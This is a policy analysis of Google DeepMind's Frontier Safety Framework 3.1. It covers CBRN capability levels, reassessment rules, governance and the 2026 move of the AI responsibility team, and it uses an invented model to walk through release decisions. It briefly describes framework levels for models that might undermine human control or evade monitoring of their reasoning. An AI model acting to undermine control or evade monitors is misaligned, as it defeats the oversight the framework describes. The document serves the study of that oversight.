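The manipulation study differs from the AI responsibility team's research on the psychological effects of chatbots in that it tests whether a chatbot can get people to sign a petition, not whether it makes them lonely or dependent. The two sound similar, though, and the same specialists could well do both. Neither Shopifreaks nor Blueprint for Free Speech mentions the manipulation tests in its summary of the Wall Street Journal's story. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind names only the ethics committee that approved the study. The committee operates within Google DeepMind, but outside academics chair and staff it.

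Google DeepMind's Cybersecurity team checked the outside testers' hacking results. The same report attributes the review of the internal results to "cybersecurity experts" without naming their team. Big Sleep, another Google team, built one of the tests for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which was separate from the Framework assessment. DIGITIMES reported concern inside Google that the move could make the AI responsibility team less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models. This suggests the team had some role in assessing hacking risks, though it may only have reviewed other people's results.

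Google DeepMind names no team for the AI research or misalignment tests. It refers only to internal experts.

An unsigned Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, says that the safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in Google DeepMind. Blueprint for Free Speech partly supports this. It reports that some members of the AI responsibility team asked to join research teams that were staying and that Google refused, but it does not name those teams. Even if the summary's list is right, it does not show who ran which test, because "security" could mean testing Gemini's hacking ability or protecting Google's own systems, and "model behaviour" could cover anything from misalignment to the tone of a refusal.

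Google DeepMind says in the Gemini 3.6 Flash card that specialists in Google's Trust & Safety organisation carried out manual red teaming on child safety and Google's other content policies. It reported this work separately from the Framework assessment.

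## April 2026: the rules in force when the team moved

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026, was in force when the AI responsibility team moved that September. Google does not seem to have replaced it soon afterwards. It was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (Rijo, 2026). In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still had separate CBRN sections for the critical level and the tracked level, which version 3.1 introduced.

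The Framework is a company policy that Google wrote and can change. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, describes the February 2025 edition as "enacted by a private-sector company".

frontierrisk noted that version 3.1 was the only edition without a press release, though Google did add a short note to the post in which Flynn and colleagues had introduced version 3.0. Google DeepMind's change log lists six changes: the tracked levels, tighter security, the merging of misalignment with AI research, a glossary, a description of governance and "more detail" on risk management. The last item understates the change, because some of the added detail alters when Google has to retest a model and how it may respond to an alert.

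### The levels

The Framework now has two CBRN levels. Both concern uplift to people with low to medium resources in "reference scenarios", the specific attacks Google has studied.

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | "Material risk of CBRN attacks" that could cause "significant but not severe harm" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Alert threshold below it | None mentioned | Yes |
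| Recommended security for the weights | None stated | Security Level 2+ |
| Needed before external release | Residual risk assessment | Residual risk assessment and safety case |

The tracked level covers models that could help with a smaller attack but not a very large one. Under the earlier editions, such models did not have to go through the Framework's safeguards process. frontierrisk called the tracked level's earlier trigger good practice and suggested that other companies consider something similar.

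Google does not put a number on "significant" or "severe", and frontierrisk asked it to explain the difference. If testers found that a model would help with an attack that might kill 200 people, they could not tell from the Framework which level applies. The level determines whether Google needs a safety case. Google may have internal figures, but publishing a casualty figure alone would do little to help an attacker, and Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published theirs.

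Security Level 2+ is meant to protect model weights from theft and unauthorised changes. It starts from RAND's second level, which version 3.0 recommended, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind says this may involve, for example, background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The change partly addresses the worry that a capable group could steal a model and leak it. Google can still accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models.

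An employee could also misuse a model without stealing it. Google DeepMind says its background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with this risk for now. Under version 3.1, Google can therefore use a model at the CBRN critical level internally without approved deployment safeguards, but it must show that those safeguards are adequate before it gives the model to outsiders.

The other tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had used almost the same words for an exploratory critical level. That level was in a higher tier, but it was only illustrative and had no rule for accepting risk. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google now has to assess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from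 sensitive uses inside the company. Google also dropped a second exploratory level, for models that might undermine control undetected even while someone monitored their reasoning.

### From identifying a risk to accepting it

The procedure has five steps, which Google repeats as appropriate during a model's development and after its release. One of them, risk identification, includes the kind of threat modelling Google did for Gemini 3 Pro, and it produces the scenarios and capability levels. If staff overlook a route to an attack at this stage, later tests may not cover it.

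In the inherent risk assessment, staff examine what the model could do without safeguards. For a new frontier model, they carry out a critical capability assessment, which is a full review against the levels. This review is based mainly on early warning evaluations, which target the scenarios from the first step. Staff may also consider outside tests and what they have learned from monitoring models already in use.

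In this step testers also check whether the model has reached an alert threshold. In its glossary, Google DeepMind says these thresholds are set "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, but it had called them "significantly below" those levels when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached one. A narrow margin gives fewer false alarms, but it makes a model just below the alert threshold more likely to pass the critical level before the next assessment.

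When a model triggers an alert, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and Google draws up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind had suggested extra assessments for a distant model. Moving the threshold makes sense if it was set too low. But because Google does not publish the CBRN threshold, an outsider who sees no alert for the next model cannot tell whether that model was weaker or the threshold had moved.

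Google mitigates risk with security measures that protect the model's weights and deployment safeguards that make the model harder to misuse through its own services. Google may wait until a model reaches a level before deciding exactly which safeguards to use, because it cannot always predict what will work. It also applies some safeguards earlier, as it did with CBRN filters on models below the alert threshold.

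Staff then carry out a residual risk assessment to judge how much danger remains. Testers try to get past the safeguards, and staff estimate how likely someone is to defeat them and what would happen next. They can also consider the size of the release, past attempts at misuse and the models other companies offer. For a model at a critical level, staff must add a safety case to this assessment.

The last step is risk acceptance. If a model has reached no level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If it has reached either CBRN level, Google must find its security adequate and, for an external release, judge that the risk remaining after deployment safeguards is acceptable. Version 3.0 introduced the equivalent conditions with "for example". Version 3.1 omits that phrase, which makes the conditions firmer, but it still doesn't define "acceptable" in a way that an outsider could apply.

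If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google also "aims" to give governments relevant information, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. This aim is weaker than a commitment and would not cover a model whose safeguards Google considers sufficient.

### When a lighter check is enough

Google has to complete a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. In the glossary, Google DeepMind defines a frontier model partly as one whose general abilities, in reasoning and in acting as an agent, "near or exceed" those of other Google models. Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A model can therefore go through a great deal of later training and still count as a new version of an old model, which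 Google may not have to assess in full.

Version 3.1 requires another full assessment of a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.0 required one whenever the first condition was met, until Google DeepMind retired the model or deployed a more capable one. The possible effect on Google's earlier reasoning was the explanation for that rule, but is now a separate condition, so Google can acknowledge a large improvement and still decide against a full assessment.

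To make that decision, staff carry out what Google calls a material capability change assessment, usually at the end of a round of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves). They look at where the version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run shorter versions of the early warning evaluations, such as the automated exams. Staff can also use this check to tell whether a model that is not at the frontier needs a full assessment.

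The second condition is sensible because a model might get much better at translating poetry, for example, without becoming more useful to an attacker, and retesting it would take up the time of scarce weapons specialists. But Google must predict whether an improvement matters for weapons before running the tests that would best show whether it does. Automated exams can help with the prediction, but they were already the least informative evidence about Gemini's CBRN abilities. Google relied on such a prediction for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July 2026, and about three weeks later that model's successor set off an alert.

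Frequent releases make the lighter check more important. Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives 2 September 2026 as the latest date for Gemini 3.8 Flash, less than three weeks after Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash. A full round of red teaming might take longer than the gap between versions.

Google also makes an exception for low-risk external deployments, which it describes as small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. A footnote gives "a small number of trusted testers" as an example. Google may skip the critical capability assessment for such a release if "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical capability level. In effect, reviewers are supposed to rely on the small size of the group to limit the risk.

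Without an exception like this, outside testers could hardly help with an assessment, because giving them the model would itself be an external deployment. But the footnote also refers to a safety case "where a CCL has been reached" (a CCL is a critical capability level). It is unclear how the reviewers would know that a model had reached one if nobody had assessed it. Google also doesn't limit the number of testers or say what makes them trusted. The lack of a limit matters for cautious releases of powerful models, because a restricted group can still be large. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would at first withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public and give it only to a restricted group.

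### An invented model, from training to release

Suppose Google has trained a model called Gemini X. The model, results and decisions below are invented, but the order of events follows version 3.1. Each point where someone has to use judgement is numbered.

Gemini X comes from a new training run. It is better than Google's best public model at coding and slightly worse at reasoning. Staff decide it is close enough to that model to count as a frontier model (judgement 1), so it needs a full assessment. Google's biologists have become worried about models that can operate software for designing experiments. They write a new attack scenario and decide the likely harm would be significant but not severe (judgement 2).

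A product manager wants 30 outside companies to try Gemini X before the tests are finished. The reviewers must decide whether that release is small enough, and whether they could accept the risk if the model later turned out to have reached a CBRN level (judgement 3). They agree to let ten companies try it.

Testers then begin the full assessment. Gemini X scores 85% on a virology exam, but the score is little help in deciding which levels the model has reached. In red teaming, 3 of 12 experts obtain complete, usable instructions in the new scenario, but none do so in the scenarios for larger attacks. The testers have to decide whether they have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities (judgement 4), whether a person with medium resources could do what those three experts did (judgement 5), and how close the model came to helping with a larger attack (judgement 6). They conclude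 that Gemini X has reached the tracked level and the alert threshold, but not the critical level.

Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter. A red team tries 200 jailbreaks, and four produce usable help. After repairs, the team tries another 200 and one works. Someone must decide whether one success in 200 is few enough (judgement 7). Someone must also decide whether the weights are secure enough, since Google recommends no particular security level for the tracked level (judgement 8). A competitor already offers a model with weaker filters that, according to the competitor's own report, has reached a similar level. The staff who write the residual risk assessment must decide how much weight to give this (judgement 9).

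The reviewers accept the remaining risk (judgement 10), and Google releases Gemini X. They do not need a safety case, but they would have needed one if the testers had put the model at the critical level.

Three months later, further training produces Gemini X.1, which scores 75% on a coding benchmark instead of 60%. Staff agree that the gain is material (judgement 11). But the model's scores on the automated biology exams have not changed, so staff decide that the gain could not undermine the reasons for accepting the risk (judgement 12). They skip the full assessment. They may be wrong, because the exams do not test the use of software, and better coding could make Gemini X.1 more useful in the one scenario where Gemini X had already caused concern.

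Some of these judgements are predictions that better experiments could check, for example by giving Gemini X to people with medium resources and comparing their plans with those of people who had only the internet. Other judgements are about how much risk to accept. No experiment can show that one successful jailbreak in 200 is few enough, because that depends on how much harm people outside Google should have to risk for the benefits of a release. So it matters who the reviewers are, even if the testers do everything well.

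### Who reviews and approves

Section 4 of the Framework, on governance, is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind says that it has a comprehensive structure for carrying out the procedure, has allocated responsibilities at all levels, and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with ways to escalate a problem. The section names no council, team or division, and the Framework never mentions the AI responsibility team or Global Affairs.

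Google does not identify the "governance function" that can exempt low-risk deployments. This function must also accept the remaining risk before Google gives outsiders a model that has reached a level, and it reviews material updates to a safety case after release. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new editions of the Framework. Google does not say whether the two phrases refer to the same people.

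frontierrisk pointed out that the section does not show who makes which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Disagreement is a realistic prospect. In the invented case, a biologist might think that three experts' success puts Gemini X at the critical level, while a colleague thinks that only an expert could have managed it. The Framework gives no way to settle the matter.

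Google names four bodies in other documents, which describe them as they stood before the move.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it does | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind | Not stated | Approves model releases | Not stated |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King; other members not stated | Reviews Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles | Not stated |
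| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg; other members not stated | Works with the Responsibility and Safety Council on extreme risks from future systems | Not stated |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Gives advice on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Advises the board and management |

The "governance function" that accepts risk before a release is most likely the Launch Review forum, because Google said in February 2026 that the forum approves model releases. The Responsibility and Safety Council was probably also involved, at least when there was a safety case, since it reviewed the one for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in 2025. But version 3.1 requires no safety case for a model at the tracked level, so it is uncertain whether the council would have seen a model like Gemini X.

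The AGI Futures Council is the only one of the four with known members from Alphabet's board. It could in principle question a decision from a level above both Google DeepMind and Global Affairs. But Google describes the council's role as advisory, on subjects ranging from technical safety to ambitious scientific projects and international standards, and does not say that it votes on particular models. Google also reviews applications separately from the models behind them, so approving a Gemini model does not automatically approve every product that uses it.

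The Framework assigns work to functions without naming them, so Google could move the AI responsibility team without changing the rules. The levels and the procedure would stay the same, but some of the people making the judgements would have a new chain of command. The April edition was already vague about where the work belongs. As frontierrisk noticed, Google calls itself "Google" in that edition, where earlier ones had "Google DeepMind". There is no evidence that Google made this change with the move in mind, but the new wording fits an approving body in any division.

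Google has reorganised its responsible-AI staff so often that a policy naming each team would soon have gone out of date, which is a good reason to leave the names out. The policy could instead describe the reviewers' position. For example, it could require that the person who accepts a model's remaining risk not report to the executive responsible for its launch. This rule would apply wherever the reviewers worked, and outsiders would know what to ask about after a reorganisation.

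Other companies give the subject more space. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has one section on who is responsible for managing risk and another on input from external experts. Separate sections do not make a reviewer independent, but they give readers a place to check whether one is named.

Google must review the Framework's adequacy and its own adherence to it at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" either one. Under version 3.0, Google had promised to update the document every year, but version 3.1 requires only the review. Moving a testing team would require an early review only if someone at Google concluded that the move had weakened the work. Google does not promise to publish the findings.

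### Rival models, proportionality and subjective analysis

As in version 3.0, when Google decides whether to release a model, it can count in favour of release that a rival's equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about securing model weights, and may lower the recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection.

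This often describes a single decision correctly. An attacker who can already get an answer from one chatbot gains little from a second that gives the same answer and refuses more often. Withholding the second would mostly hurt its legitimate users. Google also limits the comparison to publicly available models and treats it as one consideration among several.

When several companies reason this way, they can undercount the risk they add together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world can expect 0.010 successful attacks a year if every company guards its models well. One badly guarded model raises the figure to 0.015. A second raises it only to 0.016, because most would-be attackers already use the first. The second company can say that its release added 0.001. But the first company can now say the same, since withdrawing its model would lower the figure only to 0.015. Each company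 appears responsible for 0.001, although together they added 0.006.

Google calls the safety of frontier AI "a global public good" and says that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. This is a fair point about how little one careful company can achieve. It is also a reason for a leading company to keep its standard when a competitor does not, because each release with weak safeguards makes the next one easier to justify.

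Comparing Gemini with competitors' models also raises practical difficulties. A competitor may repair its filters a month after the comparison, leaving Google's model as the easiest one to misuse. Google says it may update its assessments after release in response to monitoring and incidents, but it does not commit to checking whether the comparison still holds. Two models at the same level may also have different gaps, so an attacker could use one to fill in instructions missing from the other. Judging a competitor's model requires good evidence about its abilities and safeguards, and even Google's tests of its own models depend heavily on expert opinion.

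Under the clause, the people who accept the risk may also use a different baseline from the testers. Testers measure uplift against a world without generative AI, while those people may compare the release with a world that already has many AI models. Both comparisons can be legitimate, since one measures how dangerous a model is and the other measures what its release would change. But as more companies release models at the critical level, reaching that level could matter less to the final decision, even though the danger it describes would be the same.

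By August 2026, Google had not reported that any Gemini model had definitely reached either CBRN level, so there is no public case in which a release decision about CBRN risk depended on the clause. The clause would be easier to judge if Google committed to disclosing when it relies on the clause and which model it used for the comparison.

Google also says that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected impact of a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Few people would want the same restrictions on a model that could help with a small attack as on one that could help kill thousands, and strict filters can obstruct vaccine research. Google applies this balance to the security of model weights. It rejects more burdensome protection at the hacking level, partly because defenders could adapt after a theft, but recommends much stronger protection for a model that could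 fully automate AI research, despite "substantial innovation costs".

Google outlines both the benefits and the drawbacks of tighter security for model weights, but it gives no comparable reasoning for how much misuse it would tolerate after a CBRN release. Google would lose much from a delay, while most of the harm from a mistake would fall on the victims of an attack. That gives the company a reason to overestimate the value of innovation, even if everyone involved is sincere. Its proportionality argument is therefore most convincing where it publishes both sides of the comparison.

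Google warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. Google is right to admit this, and a more rigid rule could easily be worse. A ban on any model that beat human experts on a biology exam would have blocked Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Hong and colleagues' trial found that models of that generation gave beginners no significant benefit on the trial's core tasks. A rule based on exams could also be too lenient, since Deep Think's alert came largely from expert opinion.

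The objection to subjective analysis is mainly that outsiders have little means of checking it. frontierrisk thought version 3.1 was a meaningful improvement but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Google says it may involve external parties, but doesn't specify when, what they would see or how much influence they would have. frontierrisk contrasted this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. If Google made a similar commitment, its experts could still use their judgement, but someone outside the company would sometimes review it.

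## August and September 2026: the move to Global Affairs

Google changed the leadership of Google DeepMind about a month before the AI responsibility team moved. On 5 August 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory, would stop running it and become its chair. Hassabis also became chief scientist of Alphabet and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

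In his message, which Google published, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu responsibility for Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. The head of the laboratory was now directly responsible for both building the models and getting them to users. Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Neither he nor Hassabis, who sent a separate message, mentioned the AI responsibility team or testing before release.

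Pichai also announced that Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Sanjay Ghemawat, another senior engineer. A Google spokesperson said Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role were unrelated, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### A less separate laboratory

Google was trying to release models faster. At an April meeting of hundreds of employees, co-founder Sergey Brin urged Google DeepMind to speed up, according to one unnamed person cited in Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was due in June but missed three deadlines and was still in testing in early August. Three engineers blamed the company's neglect of coding abilities, so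 there is no sign that safety tests caused the delay. Still, a request for two more weeks of testing is unlikely to be welcome when a model is already late.

The same engineers thought power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence because it no longer had its own chief executive. One called the change a "small step" in a continuing trend. Another said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis.

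Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View within the past year and taken oversight of Gemini with him. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) also reported that Google was concentrating its AI leadership there. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting, and said that Google DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. That assurance covered the laboratory, whose AI responsibility team was preparing to leave by the end of the month.

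### The internal email and the objections

Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*, on the website Shopifreaks, that Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the news after seeing the internal email that announced the transfer. Blueprint for Free Speech describes the transfer as part of a broader integration of Google DeepMind with the rest of the company. The Shopifreaks, Blueprint and DIGITIMES accounts all appeared before the transfer was due, so they are evidence of what Google planned and what employees expected, but not of how the new arrangement worked.

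Employees told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. They also feared it would be harder to ask the right research questions. This fear makes sense given how testers choose attack scenarios. A biologist who hears that developers are training Gemini to operate laboratory software can write a scenario that involves it. If a colleague sees only the finished model, they may keep asking it about published protocols and get accurate results that don't cover its use of laboratory software.

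Some members of the team asked to join research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. The published accounts do not include how many asked, or whether any of them worked on weapons risks. Google had a reasonable motive to refuse if it wanted the team to keep working, because a specialised team can lose a whole area of expertise when one or two people leave. But specialists who are refused a transfer can still leave Google. Daily News mentions fears that people would leave, though its unsigned summary is a weaker source than the others.

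Some of the objections may also have had little to do with testing. Engineers told Nolan that many colleagues were upset about losing their identity as part of DeepMind, and people in the AI responsibility team may well have felt the same. Their warnings about access could still be right, since they knew how much they depended on informal contact with Gemini's developers.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It told the Journal that many teams worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Combining the teams could plausibly help. If Trust and Safety was still part of Global Affairs, its staff could tell the people testing Gemini for weapons risks which tricks users try, and the testers could warn Trust and Safety staff what to look for.

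Employees worried that the move would take them further from the developers. Google replied that they would be closer to other responsibility staff, which could also be true. Google had treated distance from developers as a problem in April 2024, when it moved other responsible-AI teams into Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google did not explain why that reason no longer applied in the statement that Blueprint for Free Speech quotes.

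News of the transfer also came at an awkward time, about two weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash set off a CBRN alert in mid-August. Nothing suggests that the alert caused the move. But if the AI responsibility team helped with the follow-up that the Framework requires after an alert, it may have been doing that work while changing divisions.

### Reporting lines

Kent Walker led Global Affairs. Google's *Featured authors* list, which already gives Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu their new titles, names him as the division's president. Before the move, Helen King led the AI responsibility team and may have reported to Hassabis directly or to another executive in the laboratory. Google has not published her position in Global Affairs.

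| | Before 5 August 2026 | From 5 August until the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of the AI responsibility team | Helen King | Helen King | Probably King |
| Her immediate manager | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Head of her division | Demis Hassabis | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Kent Walker |
| Head of Gemini's development | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu | Kavukcuoglu |
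| First executive above both testers and developers | Probably Hassabis | Kavukcuoglu | Probably Pichai |

The last row matters most for independence. Constantin reports that Kavukcuoglu used to answer to Hassabis, so until August the testers and Gemini's developers both worked under Hassabis. He had already handed much of the daily work on Gemini to Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, and said in his own message that the models had been in their hands "for a while". After Hassabis stepped back, the testers belonged for about a month to a laboratory run by the executive responsible for Gemini.

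Suppose testers conclude, ten days before a launch, that a model may have reached the CBRN critical level. The developers disagree because they think the red team's experts supplied most of the skill. In July, King could have taken the dispute to Hassabis. In late August, it would have gone to Kavukcuoglu, who would have had to rule on an objection to his own launch. After the transfer, King could ask Walker to raise it with Kavukcuoglu, as one division head to another. If the two could not agree, Pichai would have to decide.

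The move could make a serious warning harder to suppress, since overruling it might require the chief executive's attention. It may also make small disagreements harder to settle. Testers might want three more days of red teaming, a newer checkpoint, or an hour with the engineer who trained the model, and such requests are too minor to take to the chief executive. A shared manager can settle them quickly when testers and developers belong to the same laboratory. Otherwise, the developers can often say they are too busy, unless a rule obliges them to help.

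Pichai also has a stake in release dates because he answers for the whole company's results, and he had just told employees to move fast. After the transfer, the testers no longer reported to the executive who ships Gemini, but Pichai, as that executive's boss, probably still had the final say in any dispute.

Walker's background is in law and policy. Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*, a short biography, says he began as a federal prosecutor and now oversees legal matters, government affairs, content policy and responsible innovation at Google. He is therefore used to hearing that a product could get the company into trouble, but he is less likely to be able to judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work. He might defer to his specialists, which would protect them, but he might equally struggle to defend their conclusion when Gemini's engineers challenge it on technical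 grounds.

### What testers need from developers

Google could have changed the team's manager without changing its access to models. Daily News reports one assurance, that the team would keep its access to Google DeepMind's computing resources. Neither Drecksler nor Blueprint for Free Speech reports a similar assurance about anything else the team needs.

| Kind of access | Why testers need it | What the press accounts report |
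|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints before release | To find problems early and confirm results on the version that ships | Staff feared seeing less of the Gemini work |
| A version trained not to refuse, or with refusals removed | To measure ability without safeguards | Nothing |
| Computing power | To repeat tests and give the model time and tools | The team keeps it, according to Daily News |
| Information about training | To know what has changed and which tests to add | Nothing specific |
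| Contact with developers | To get the best performance from the model and learn of late changes | Staff feared losing sight of what developers were doing |

The amount of computing power available for testing can change the results. Gemini 3 Pro was given 75 attempts at each of 50 hacking challenges, or as many as 3,750 runs. With 75 attempts, a model that succeeds once in 50 tries has about a 78% chance of passing a challenge. With only enough computing power for 15 attempts, the chance would fall to about 26%, and the same model would probably seem unable to do the task. So the reported assurance is valuable, provided that it covers both the amount of computing power and the team's place in the queue, because a team with access to a system can still have to wait behind every training run.

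Refusals can distort a test even more. Suppose a model could give correct, dangerous answers to 30 out of 100 questions, but its training makes it refuse 25 of those 30. Testers who count refusals as failures would report a score of 5%. A version without refusals would score 30%, which is closer to the capability that the critical level concerns. Google DeepMind had not said whether experts used such a version in the CBRN tests of Gemini 3 Pro, so it is unclear whether the team had such access even before it moved.

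A version without refusals is also one of the most dangerous things in the laboratory, because anyone who obtained it would not need to jailbreak it. The April edition of the Framework recommends stronger protection against insiders for models at the CBRN critical level. Security staff who follow that advice will want fewer people to handle such models, and may be especially reluctant to give access to people in another division. Limiting access in this way would improve security but make testing harder. Google could solve this by letting named testers use the model on Google DeepMind's own secure systems, without moving the weights.

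Staff need to know what developers changed in training, partly so they can predict whether a new version needs a full assessment. If engineers added a large amount of biology to the training data, for example, a chemist or biologist would want to reassess the model even if its general benchmark scores had hardly changed. Testers also need to know whether the training data contained questions from their exams, since a model that has memorised the answers will seem more capable than it is.

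Late changes to a model are a particular problem for testers who work at a distance from its developers. Suppose testers receive a checkpoint on Monday, and on Thursday the developers replace the final stage of training because the model writes clumsy code. If the testers hear about the change that day, they can switch to the new version. If they learn of it only from the launch documents, they could have spent three weeks testing a version that Google no longer plans to release. They would then have to judge whether the two versions are similar enough for the results to apply, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Pro.

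People share much of this knowledge informally, in joint meetings, chat channels and lunch conversations. Permissions would survive a reorganisation unless someone revoked them, but informal contact might fade over several months as people change jobs and new employees never get to know one another. The staff's fear is therefore hard to test early, because access could be good in the week of the transfer and worse a year later without anyone having decided to restrict it.

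Google could guard against this with a written rule, such as one requiring developers to give testers every release candidate, with a description of what changed, a set number of days before launch. The testers' place in the company would then matter less. The Framework doesn't say how early the testers must receive a model or what must come with it.

### The team's part in release decisions

Google promised that the responsibility teams would be better able to "inform" safety. This is a modest promise, because a team can inform a decision by sending a memo that the decision-makers ignore. Google did not say publicly that the AI responsibility team would continue to run CBRN tests under the Framework, that its conclusions would carry the same weight, or that anyone on the team could delay a launch.

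The team probably continued to do at least some of the testing, because such specialists are hard to replace in a few weeks. But Google DeepMind's safeguards engineers had related skills. Google could have left all the weapons tests with the transferred team, given some to engineers who stayed, or asked both groups to check each other's work. Cross-checking would cost more but would probably be safest, since a second group might notice a weak prompt or a missing scenario.

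Google has also not said whether King remained co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council after the move. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in a December 2025 post on its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute that the council monitors emerging risks across teams and reviews ethics and safety assessments. If King kept the role, she still has a formal way to raise concerns inside the laboratory, and the transfer changes less than it appears to on the organisation chart. If she lost it, the team no longer has its most senior known representative in Google DeepMind's own reviews.

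The testers may also have left the division while the people who approve releases, in the Launch Review forum, stayed. The testers would then present their evidence to a forum where most members reported to someone else. The forum could also have gained a member from Global Affairs. Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), published before the move, says that AI launches go through "expert reviews", which could involve experts from any division.

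It also matters whether testers such as the chemist in Google DeepMind's job listing still brief executives themselves before a release. A tester can explain that two conversations were very alarming despite the average score, or that the red team ran out of time. If the executives saw the chemist's findings only as a line in a table, they would miss most of that detail, even if the chemist ran the same tests as before.

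### Would more distance make the testers independent?

Many banks and other large companies organise risk management using a model called the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business, who create the risks and have to control them day to day. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge what the business does. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors as well as to management.

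Gemini's developers belong to the first line because they train the model, and they or close colleagues build its safeguards. The AI responsibility team fits best in the second line, because it tests other people's work and may have to object to a release. Before the move it was a second-line team in a first-line division. Under Hassabis the team had some protection, because the head of the laboratory was not also running Gemini day to day. It would have had less under Kavukcuoglu. A bank would have a similar problem if it put its risk officers under the head of trading, who would decide their pay and promotion and want them to approve trades.

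The argument for moving the team is fairly strong, and it became stronger in August. Testers outside Google DeepMind no longer depend for their budgets or careers on the executive whose launch they may delay. That executive was under pressure because Gemini was behind its rivals, the flagship model was late, and both Brin and Pichai wanted more speed.

However, Google did not make this argument in its public statement. It said the benefit was closer cooperation between responsibility teams, and employees told managers that they expected to become less independent. If Google had moved the testers to free them from release pressure, it would probably have said so and explained what powers they would have after the move, so any gain in independence may be a side effect.

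The choice of Global Affairs creates a different conflict, because that division tries to persuade governments to adopt policies that suit Google. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would be useful to politicians who want stricter AI rules, while a finding of "modest uplift" would be useful to the company. Testers reach their CBRN conclusions through holistic judgement, so they can often choose between two defensible descriptions of the same evidence. A manager could influence that choice without anyone falsifying a result, for example by asking whether "actionable" is the right word or suggesting that testers wait for one more test before calling something an alert.

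Global Affairs also has reasons to want accurate findings. Its lawyers and lobbyists would have to answer to governments after a disaster, and would be especially embarrassed if they had told ministers the model was safe. A warning before release would do the company much less harm than an investigation afterwards. These reasons probably favour accuracy within the company more than full publication. Walker's staff could want to know everything about Gemini's dangers and still prefer that outsiders read a single row in a model card. Lawyers may also discourage people from writing down worries in case a court later asks to see them, and a tester who cannot write down a doubt will find it harder to get anyone to act on it.

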